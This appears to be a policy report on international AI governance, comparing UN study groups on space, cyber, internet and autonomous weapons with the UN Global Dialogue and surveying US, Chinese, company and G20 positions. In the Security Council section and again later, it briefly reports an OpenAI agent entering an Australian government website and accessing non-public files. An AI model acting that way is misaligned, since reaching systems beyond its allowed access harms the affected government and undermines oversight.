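The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In December 1958, the General Assembly created a temporary Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space with 18 members. The Soviet Union thought the membership favoured the West and refused to take part. Poland, Czechoslovakia, India and the United Arab Republic (then a union of Egypt and Syria) also stayed away.

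The remaining 13 states reported in 1959. They listed the legal questions that space flight would raise and advised against creating a new international agency for the time being, much as the Advisory Body on AI did in 2024. In December 1959, the General Assembly made the committee permanent and gave it 24 members, including more Soviet allies. But disputes over procedure kept it from meeting until November 1961.

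In 1962 the space committee agreed to try to make decisions without votes. This let each superpower block what it disliked, which probably gave the Soviet Union a reason to attend. The rule therefore helped to get the committee working, although the same rule has held back the talks on autonomous weapons.

In 1963, the General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for space that contained much of the later Outer Space Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a draft treaty in June 1966, and the committee's legal experts had combined most of the two drafts by September. States signed the treaty in January 1967. It took effect that October and now has 118 parties.

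The treaty bars countries from claiming the Moon or putting nuclear weapons in orbit. It also allows private companies to operate in space if their governments authorise and supervise them, and makes each government internationally responsible for what its companies do. This was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies. A similar rule for AI would require governments to supervise the frontier developers based in their countries.

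Both superpowers had good reasons to sign. Each feared that the other would claim the Moon or station bombs in orbit, and neither gave up much, since missiles on the ground could already reach their targets. Compliance was harder to check because the treaty set up no inspectors for satellites, although it lets states visit one another's stations on the Moon.

The committee's last treaty was the 1979 Moon Agreement, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. Since then, the committee has produced guidelines and principles that do not bind states. Its membership has grown from 28 states when it drafted the 1967 treaty to 104, which makes consensus harder. But the leading powers had also lost interest in new treaties, so the committee's size may not be the main reason it stopped producing them.

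### The four cases side by side

| | Cybersecurity | Internet governance | Autonomous weapons | Outer space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study group | 15 governmental experts, 2004 | 40 people from governments, companies and civil society, 2004 | Open meeting of experts, 2014 | 18 states, of which 13 took part, 1958 |
| Who takes part now | All states; others with restrictions | Anyone | All states, international organisations and campaign groups | 104 states, with observers |
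| Decision rule | Consensus; the Assembly voted to create new groups | The forum takes no decisions | Consensus | Agreement without votes, since 1962 |
| Main output | 11 voluntary norms | Discussion and policy advice | 11 guiding principles; elements of an instrument | Treaty of 1967 and four later ones |
| Permanent body | Agreed in 2025 | Forum since 2006, permanent since 2025 | None; mandate runs to 2028 | Since 1959 |
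| Highest step on the scale | Common commitments, voluntary | Regular discussion | Common principles, not binding in themselves | Binding commitments, with little monitoring |
| What moved it on | Votes in 2018; wider membership | A compromise that left ICANN alone | Campaigners; a mandate that left legal status open | A deal between the superpowers |
| What held it back | Disputes over international law | No authority | Opposition from leading military powers | Soviet boycott; later, little interest in new treaties |

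The internet forum, the least powerful of the four, became permanent without anyone asking for a vote. A forum becoming permanent is therefore only weak evidence that it will eventually make rules.

### What could explain the differences?

There are several plausible explanations for why a study group lasts or grows. Most of them fail in at least one case.

| Explanation | Cybersecurity | Internet governance | Autonomous weapons | Outer space |
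|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading powers supported it | Yes for talks and norms; divided on binding law | Yes, for a forum without authority | Yes for talks; no for binding rules | Yes, from the early 1960s |
| The subject was narrow | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| It had a fixed deadline | Yes, for each group | Yes, the 2005 summit | Yes, for each mandate | No, for the treaty |
| A crisis came first | Several cyberattacks | No | Wars in which armies used more autonomous weapons | Sputnik, then the Cuban missile crisis |
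| Membership was open | Only from 2019 | Yes | Yes | No |

Support from leading powers is the explanation that best fits these cases, provided we consider what they supported. The United States was willing to accept an internet forum that had no authority over ICANN, and the forum was set up on those terms. Russia and the United States both accept talks on autonomous weapons but oppose binding limits, and the talks continue without producing any. On space, both superpowers wanted a treaty. The explanation would be circular if we inferred what governments wanted from what they later signed, but there is earlier evidence. The superpowers published their own drafts before the main treaty talks in 1966, and Russia stated its objections to new weapons rules two months before the 2026 conference.

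A majority in the General Assembly can still start a forum without a leading power's support. In 2018, the Assembly created the open-ended group on cybersecurity although the United States voted against it. A leading power that opposed a forum may join later if the forum looks likely to matter, but the majority cannot make that power accept limits.

A narrow subject seems to help less than one might expect. Autonomous weapons are the narrowest of the four subjects and have no treaty, while the space treaty covers subjects as different as astronauts in distress and nuclear weapons. Governments can also see more clearly what they would have to give up when the subject is narrow.

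Deadlines help groups finish but have little effect on how strong the result is. The second cyber group reached agreement in the last week of its mandate, as did the weapons experts in September 2026, but the cyber experts of 2017 missed their deadline. Guterres had wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but the states that opposed binding rules had no reason to hurry because they were content with no treaty. Austria's complaint about last-minute changes suggests that a deadline can even strengthen opponents' position.

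Crises put subjects on the agenda, as Sputnik did with outer space, but they probably help most when they leave the leading powers afraid of the same thing. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably also made the superpowers more willing to deal with each other. The cyber talks failed despite the WannaCry attack, and the growing use of autonomous weapons seems to have made those weapons more valuable to the countries that own them.

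Open membership makes agreements easier to accept but not necessarily easier to write. Fifteen to 25 experts wrote the cyber norms, and the open group then let every government adopt them. In the weapons talks, almost anyone could take part from the start. UN Geneva's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), a speech welcoming the first experts, praised this openness and called the convention the best forum for the subject. Openness brought in useful knowledge, but the states that opposed binding rules could still veto them.

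This analysis rests on only four cases, so it cannot prove much. Each of the five explanations can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and the four cases cover at most four of them. Several entries in the table are also judgements. For example, someone could reasonably call cybersecurity a broad subject or argue that the space race acted as a deadline.

The four efforts are also a biased sample, because all of them survived long enough to become well known. Many UN study groups publish a report and disappear. Even on space, one effort failed. In 1985, the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, set up a committee on preventing an arms race in space. The Conference had to renew the committee's mandate every year, never allowed it to negotiate properly, and stopped renewing the mandate after 1994. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia,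 were members throughout, so having leading powers as members is not enough to make a forum last.

The four cases are also not independent. Relations between Washington and Moscow affected at least three of them, and diplomats copy formats they have seen before. The evidence is enough to reject simple rules, such as "open membership produces agreement" or "a crisis produces a treaty", but the importance of leading powers is only the best available guess.

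### The Global Dialogue's closest relative

The Global Dialogue most resembles the Internet Governance Forum. People appointed by a Secretary-General proposed each meeting, and governments accepted it while they disagreed about stronger institutions. Both meet every year in changing cities, admit companies and civil society, depend heavily on donations, and publish non-binding summaries. If the Dialogue develops the same way, it will probably survive the Global Digital Compact review that begins in 2027 but may do little beyond holding discussions.

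The two also avoid some of the hardest questions. Komaitis found that military uses, mass surveillance and the power of large companies received much less attention in Geneva, and warns that such disputes will move to places with less public scrutiny. This is more likely because the two cover only civilian AI. Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace organisation that attended the Dialogue, points out that civilian and military AI largely share the same models, computing infrastructure and expertise. But a civilian mandate need not rule out agreement on military uses. The space committee's mandate also covered only peaceful uses, yet its members drafted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit, which they could do because the superpowers had already agreed on the ban.

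The Dialogue has better prospects than the internet forum had in two respects. It receives a yearly assessment from the Scientific Panel, whereas the internet forum has no scientific body. Its next co-chairs must also seek "common understandings" among states, a task the internet forum did not have. Even a fairly modest text can become the starting point for a longer one, as the weapons experts' eleven principles did.

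The comparison with the internet forum is weakest on the work that other organisations do. When governments created that forum, engineers already wrote the technical standards and ICANN already coordinated names and addresses, so the internet kept working whatever delegates said. Komaitis describes this as distributed responsibility, shared among engineers, companies and governments. AI has standards bodies too, but no organisation coordinates safety tests or incident warnings for frontier models worldwide. A forum limited to discussion therefore leaves much more undone for AI than it did for the internet.

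## Would the United States, China and others use a UN forum, or go elsewhere?

The earlier forums suggest that leading powers largely decide how far a UN body can grow. On AI, the United States accepts international discussion but rejects international rules. China wants the UN to be the main venue and has also founded its own organisation. Since September 2026, the two governments have been building a direct channel. Most other countries spread their efforts over several venues.

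### The United States

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. More than 120 states co-sponsored it, including China, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The resolution encouraged governments to develop safeguards and rules for civilian AI and to help poorer countries use the technology. That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, and in December its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI.

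Even then, American support did not extend to new institutions, as the confidential paper of April 2024 against new panels and funds shows. American cooperation began before President Biden took office. During Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped to found an international partnership on AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

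The break came on 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He said much the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States had voted against the Scientific Panel's membership eight days earlier. On 22 September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

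The American government has given several reasons of varying merit, including accountability. Kratsios said in September 2026 that the American people's representatives would make laws for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). This is a serious point, since many governments in a UN majority have never won a fair election and American voters could not remove any of them. But American decisions about AI also affect people who have no vote in the United States, as when Washington made Anthropic disable two models worldwide in June.

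Kratsios also doubts that international bodies are competent. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted such bodies to share good practice so that countries could build their own expertise. He is right about the UN's present abilities, since it has no staff who can test a frontier model. The United States is much better placed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, set up by executive order in June, under which developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The US government therefore needs a shared international assessment less than almost any other government.

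Other reasons concern China. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and foreign cultural agendas, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. CSIS notes that the plan aimed to counter this influence, but that Kratsios wanted to shrink the role of international bodies instead of leading them. That seems a poor way to reduce Chinese influence, because China remains in those bodies. Trump also believes the United States is winning a race and doesn't want to slow down. Redesigning the Dialogue would not change this, since a government that expects to win has little reason to accept limits unless it also fears what it is building.

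*Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, presents the 2025 speech as a refusal to let the UN dictate American policy. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue could do that. In 2026 Kratsios was more concerned with what they might become, and told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). On the five-step scale, he was objecting to the move from discussion to common standards or commitments.

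American officials still attend. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke in Geneva about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. In June, the United States also signed a joint statement with 34 other nations favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. It seems willing to coordinate with other countries when it can choose the partners and the subject, and it can choose neither in a forum of 193 states.

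### China

China has been more consistent than the United States. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit in 2023 and the Paris summit statement of 2025. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after the American plan, treats the UN as the main venue. In the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" that should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He also wanted technology companies to accept legal regulation and public oversight.

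These positions suit Chinese interests. Most UN members are developing countries that share China's complaints about access to technology, and a UN forum gives China an audience for its objections to American export controls on advanced chips. CSIS sees an attempt by China to weaken American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. But China's support for the UN could also be sincere. China regulates AI at home, and Zhang (2026) reports in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that its authorities released a third version of their AI safety framework on 14 September 2026.

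China has also built an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and their accompanying plan covers computing power, open ecosystems and the governance of security risks. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to create an alternative structure for AI governance.

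A country can join the new organisation for Chinese computing power and still attend the UN's Global Dialogue, so the two need not compete. But China could turn to the new organisation if progress at the UN stalls. Its 29 signatories amount to less than a sixth of the UN's membership, however, and an agreement there would not cover the leading American developers.

Nobody has yet tested how much China would accept from a UN forum. As long as the United States blocks common rules, China can support them without giving anything up. The choice would be harder if the UN proposed that foreign experts examine Chinese models before release. Fu called for companies to accept oversight but did not propose this kind of examination.

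### Europe, India, Brazil and smaller states

The European Union supports both UN bodies but depends on them less than most of their supporters do, because its AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. In Geneva its representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU has itself delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. France has gone further than the EU as a whole in asking for UN rules, though President Emmanuel Macron also told the General Assembly that France intends to compete to develop frontier models.

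India and Brazil joined China, Russia and other members of the BRICS group in July 2025 in calling for global AI governance with the UN at its centre. India has also worked outside the UN, co-hosting the Paris summit and then hosting the next one, which gave it influence over the agenda that it would not have had at a UN meeting. At the General Assembly in September 2026, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil accused a handful of technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel.

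Russia supports talks but wants national governments to keep control. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under those terms, companies and researchers would lose their place in the Global Dialogue, and a single government could block an agreement.

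Smaller states have the strongest interest in the UN because few other venues give them an equal vote, but they also have good reasons to join other groups. In June, Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva weeks later. Pax Silica may bring them investment, which the UN can't promise.

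Governments are clearly interested in discussing AI at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate, up from five four years earlier.

### The companies

The heads of two leading American AI developers asked the Security Council in September for much of what the Global Dialogue failed to agree on in July. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify what others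 were doing. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both sets of proposals.

Companies have commercial reasons to want international standards and outside testing. One international standard is cheaper to follow than dozens of national ones, and large firms can afford the tests more easily than small rivals can. Outside testing could still hurt the companies that asked for it, since evaluators might find faults in a product that is ready to sell. Their requests for such tests are therefore a better sign of sincerity than their statements of concern about risk.

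AI companies do not seem attached to the UN as the venue. Microsoft and Meta took part in the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, which the American government did not attend, but Meta used the occasion to recommend the American AI Action Plan to other countries. Some major frontier developers were absent from Geneva. Executives have had better access to leaders elsewhere, including at a working lunch during the G7 summit in June and on an ITU commission. The commission has about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and its priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

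Chinese developers are less visible. According to Zhang, the organisers invited DeepSeek and Moonshot to the Security Council meeting. But *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) names only four invited speakers, none from a Chinese company. A common test for frontier models would need these firms too, particularly because anyone can download and run many of their models.

### The Security Council's debate

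Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea called another meeting in September 2025, at which Guterres said that decisions about nuclear weapons "must rest with humans" (United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*). On 23 September 2026, France convened the first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

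The Council has advantages over the Global Dialogue because it can discuss military AI and make decisions that bind every member state. France argued that AI belonged there because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, a European diplomat gave another reason, that algorithms interacting with each other could start a war.

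Recent events had provided plenty of evidence to discuss. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it was less restricted than comparable American tools. On the same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files.

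In September, Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. In July he had defended the Panel's refusal to make recommendations. He may have been speaking for himself at the Council, but governments could easily have taken his requests as the Panel's own.

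The governments disagreed on what should follow. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public protection to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). Fu called for better emergency response and cooperation across borders. Kratsios opposed any global regulator, and Russia insisted on national control.

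The Security Council is very unlikely to adopt binding rules for now, since the United States and Russia can both veto a resolution. Smaller groups of members can still state a common view, though it doesn't commit anyone else. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece did this on AI in December 2025, according to Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The Council may be more useful in an emergency because it can meet within hours, whereas the Global Dialogue would have to wait for its next yearly session or make new arrangements.

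### Summits, the G7 and the OECD

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below an acceptable level. A summit can produce promises like these quickly because the host chooses the guests and does not need the consent of all 193 UN member states.

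The summits have since become broader and less focused on safety. The statement from the February 2025 Paris summit, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, emphasises the public interest, digital divides and the UN's development goals. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports that 61 countries were among the first to sign it, including China and India but not the United States or Britain. The statement had more signatories than earlier ones, but it was weaker on frontier risk and lacked the support of the leading AI power, although the change of government in Washington explains much of that. India hosted the next summit, and Switzerland plans to host another in 2027. Each host can change the agenda, and the summits have no permanent staff to check whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul.

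The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, once came close to creating the kind of scientific panel that the UN now has. France and Canada proposed an International Panel on AI in December 2018, modelled on the climate panel. The United States resisted it within the G7 in 2019, fearing it would lead to restrictive rules. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, which started in June 2020 with 15 members and a secretariat at the OECD. Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, helped bring the United States in, partly to counter China. The partnership's experts worked on practical projects instead of writing regular assessments for governments. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI.

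This history makes the present American position less surprising. The same official accepted international expert work on AI when it took place among friendly governments and was unlikely to produce rules, and only after the original idea was dropped.

The OECD can still do useful things that the UN hasn't managed. Under a reporting system that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, developers answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Companies choose whether to take part, and nobody audits their answers. The G7 updated the system in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no mention of it in the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian. China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD, so even a perfect version of the system would miss many of the most widely used models.

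### Government institutes, the Paris Call and the G20

For technical work, the most promising group is a network of government institutes that test AI. The United States launched it in November 2024 with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members have tested the same models side by side to see how differences in method change the results, which is work that a common standard would need. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, does not include China.

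The institutes' funding is also very unequal. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), the American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget. Yet it has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Access to American companies may therefore matter as much as money, and the other members could lose some of that access if the United States left the network.

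On 9 November 2026, Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online to try to turn this technical work into political commitments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, but no one from China.

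The result was the Paris Call for AI Security. Governments, developers and researchers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, based partly on the institutes' work. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, to disclose known risks and to build ways to stop a system. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable when a large accident crosses borders.

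These commitments are much more specific than anything in the Geneva summary, but they are still only promises. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Seven companies took part, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Macron said that everyone at the meeting had made commitments (NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026)). Taken literally, that includes Bessent, but it doesn't show that the White House now accepts international standards it has rejected all year.

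Britain wants to take similar ideas to the G20, whose members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, Russia, the EU and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. Under its four guardrails, humans could still notice when an AI system goes wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and quickly report incidents, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve the public and stay out of dangerous hands. The British institute will also publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

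The G20 has the right members for an agreement on frontier AI, unlike the G7 and the Paris meeting. But it also works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain could probably get him to accept a statement that humans should stay in control, but it would be much harder to get him to accept independent checks on American developers.

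### Washington and Beijing talk directly

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. The governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI". But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to a country it was ahead of (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

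By November, Bessent expected the United States and China to go beyond a telephone line and exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kratsios says international bodies may discuss these subjects, but this exchange would involve only the two countries with the most to share with each other.

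EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen afterwards. Without a threshold, each side can decide that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report. A third country affected by the incident would also depend on the United States or China to pass on the warning.

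Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him applying this first to any military decision and then to any "major military operation". The second version is much narrower, since a single drone strike may not be a major operation. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the talks, Washington had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China.

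The United States and China can agree on AI while competing over it. Their understanding on military decisions, though vague, covers a subject outside the Global Dialogue's mandate. Bilateral talks are less encouraging for other countries, which have no part in them and cannot check what either side has promised.

### How the venues compare

| Venue | Who takes part | American and Chinese roles | What it can do | Main weakness |
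|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel | All 193 states; companies and others in the Dialogue | US sends officials but rejects rules; China supports both bodies | Publish shared evidence, hold yearly discussions, seek common understandings | No authority over states or developers |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Both have a veto | Meet at short notice and make binding decisions | One permanent member can block any decision |
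| AI summits | States and companies that the host invites | Both signed at Bletchley; only China signed in Paris | Obtain quick political promises, including from companies | Changing agenda and little follow-up |
| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | US is a member; China is not | Develop principles and collect companies' reports in one format | Chinese developers largely outside |
| Network of AI institutes | Test bodies of nine countries and the EU | US is a member; China is not | Compare tests and develop methods | Cannot make a developer cooperate |
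| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both are members | Agree principles that each member carries out at home | Consensus; the Manchester Compact is only a proposal |
| Paris Call | Governments, seven companies, researchers | US treasury secretary attended; China not listed | Set up common evaluations and a public repository | No timetable or sanctions |
| US-China talks | Two governments | Both | Warn of incidents, exchange test methods, discuss military AI | No public thresholds; everyone else excluded |
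| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatory countries | China leads; US is outside | Support cooperation on AI development | Leading American developers outside |

None of these venues combines all the states, the main companies and a way to check that promises are kept. The UN comes closest to including all the states, and the institutes have some of the skills needed to check promises.

### One forum for everyone, or a small group?

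In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine whether one central institution would govern AI better than many separate ones. How many states should belong is a slightly different question, because a central institution could have few members and separate institutions could together include every state. But many of their arguments apply to both questions.

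A central institution has more political weight, so other organisations tend to adjust to its rules. It also makes participation easier. In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, governments could attend the G7 in Évian, the Global Dialogue and two other UN technology meetings in Geneva, and a large Chinese conference in Shanghai. The United States can send specialists to all the meetings that admit it, but a small island state may have one official for the whole subject. A scattered system therefore excludes some countries in practice, even when every meeting is open to them.

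However, central institutions can be slow and hard to change. The first round of world trade talks in 1947 took some twenty countries months, while the Uruguay Round, with more than 120 participants, took over seven years. A broad membership can also force negotiators to choose between a strong agreement that few states join and a weak one that nearly all accept. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of problems could be better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one might be worse. They expected fragmentation to continue for a while and recommended watching whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

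Six years later, there are some signs of this. Proposals from Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Burnham, as well as the Paris Call, all include common evaluation or incident reporting. The US-China talks also cover both subjects, in a more limited form. People who disagree about the venue increasingly agree about the first practical steps, though their agreement is less independent than it looks, because the Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report have probably influenced several of them.

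The best argument for starting small is that very few governments control frontier AI. Adding 190 countries to a negotiation between the United States and China would hardly increase what the agreement could restrain at present, and it would create many opportunities for delay. A small group can also share secrets, such as the details of how a model helped design a pathogen, that no sensible government would send to every foreign ministry in the world.

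Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis. In ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026), he recalls that the G20 formed small working groups, which agreed on principles that each country then carried out. This helped produce stricter rules for banks. But those governments had already suffered the same crisis, and their regulators had the legal power to inspect a bank's books. Most governments have no equivalent regulator for AI, and the American one depends largely on voluntary agreements.

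A small group also has gaps. Australia has no leading frontier developer, yet an American company's AI agent reached Australian government files. People in any country can run a downloadable model, so rules for a few developers cannot prevent every misuse. The members could also write rules that protect their own lead as well as public safety, and outsiders could not easily tell which purpose a rule served. This risk is real because one likely member openly says it wants to stay ahead of everyone else.

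Small and large forums are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. Limits on frontier models should probably begin with the few states that would have to comply with them. Common incident reports can begin with almost any group of countries, and become more useful as more join. For both the space treaty and the cyber norms, a smaller group did much of the drafting, and a larger one was useful afterward.

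States may not take the last step. Governments often choose the venue where they expect the best result, a practice Cihon, Maas and Kemp discuss as forum shopping. This can break a deadlock, as it did when supporters of a landmine ban left the talks where opponents could block them. It can also give governments an excuse to put off commitments. An American official can say at the UN that serious talks are taking place with China, and a Chinese official can say in a bilateral meeting that wider commitments belong at the UN.

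### What the UN could do without full American participation

CSIS argued in 2025 that the US rejection made the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because meaningful governance is difficult without the country that leads in AI. This is clearly right for limits on frontier AI.

Other states have more influence over what American companies sell to them. If a large group of countries adopted the same incident form and made it compulsory in their markets, OpenAI would have to use it there even if the American government opposed it. The same is true of basic safety tests for systems that governments buy. A shared form would also help governments compare what happened in Australia with similar incidents elsewhere, without asking the United States to join a new institution.

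The United States has never joined the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, mainly because it objected to the rules on deep-sea mining, but it follows many of the convention's navigation rules because its navy and trade benefit from them. American companies and officials might similarly accept a convenient UN format for reporting on AI while rejecting controls on its development. But that depends on other large markets using the format first, and the Dialogue has not yet led them to do so.

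American opposition could also make other governments cautious. The White House wants partners to build their AI systems with American technology, and many of them want the chips and investment that come with it. The 34 nations that joined the US pro-growth statement have not promised to oppose UN standards, but some would hesitate to support a standard that Washington disliked. The number of states that vote for a UN panel is therefore a poor guide to how many would impose duties on an American supplier.

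The Scientific Panel can keep working without American approval, but it might get less evidence from companies. A developer that already shares a new model with the American government might see little reason to give the UN the same results, particularly if the White House discouraged it.

The Dialogue could also help more countries join agreements made elsewhere. The Paris Call is open to new signatories, and if the G20 adopts a Manchester Compact in November 2027, the UN could give the other members of the General Assembly a chance to question it and sign up. This would be quicker than negotiating a new agreement among 193 states. But it would leave many developing countries accepting rules that others had written, which is much of what they wanted a UN forum to prevent.

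## What would the Global Dialogue need in order to coordinate states on AI risks?

Helping countries join agreements made elsewhere is a modest job, but a two-day annual meeting isn't enough to do it well. Someone has to prepare a text between meetings, know enough about AI to judge it, get information from companies, and notice when a signatory violates the agreement. The Global Dialogue has about seven months to prepare for its May 2027 meeting, with two ambassadors and staff on loan from other UN offices.

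### What a two-day meeting lacks

Six months before the Dialogue first met, Camelli and de Mooij published the most detailed plan for work between sessions. They proposed that states spend 24 months writing a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes and submit it to the General Assembly. States would settle the outline in the first six months, spend a year on thematic meetings and drafts, and negotiate in the last six months. The annexes would cover tests for frontier models, the integrity of public information, access to computing power, AI in public administration, compatible rules, and the division of work among international bodies.

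If its schedule is counted from January 2026, the plan is already behind. States were supposed to endorse the six annexes by about the time of the Geneva meeting, but they didn't. They would also still be negotiating during the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation dates to September 2027. Six annexes now seem far too many. The annexes on frontier tests and compatible rules are the most worth keeping, because they would give states shared categories of risk and a minimum standard for what developers document.

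Williams and Cha, the new co-chairs, could probably set up informal drafting groups on their own authority, because the resolution requires them to consult states. Lasting changes, such as two-year terms for co-chairs, would need the Assembly's approval. In its September paper, the Center on International Cooperation argued that whether broad participation turns into a common political position will depend on what happens in the months between sessions. That seems right, since two days in New York will leave little time to negotiate a text.

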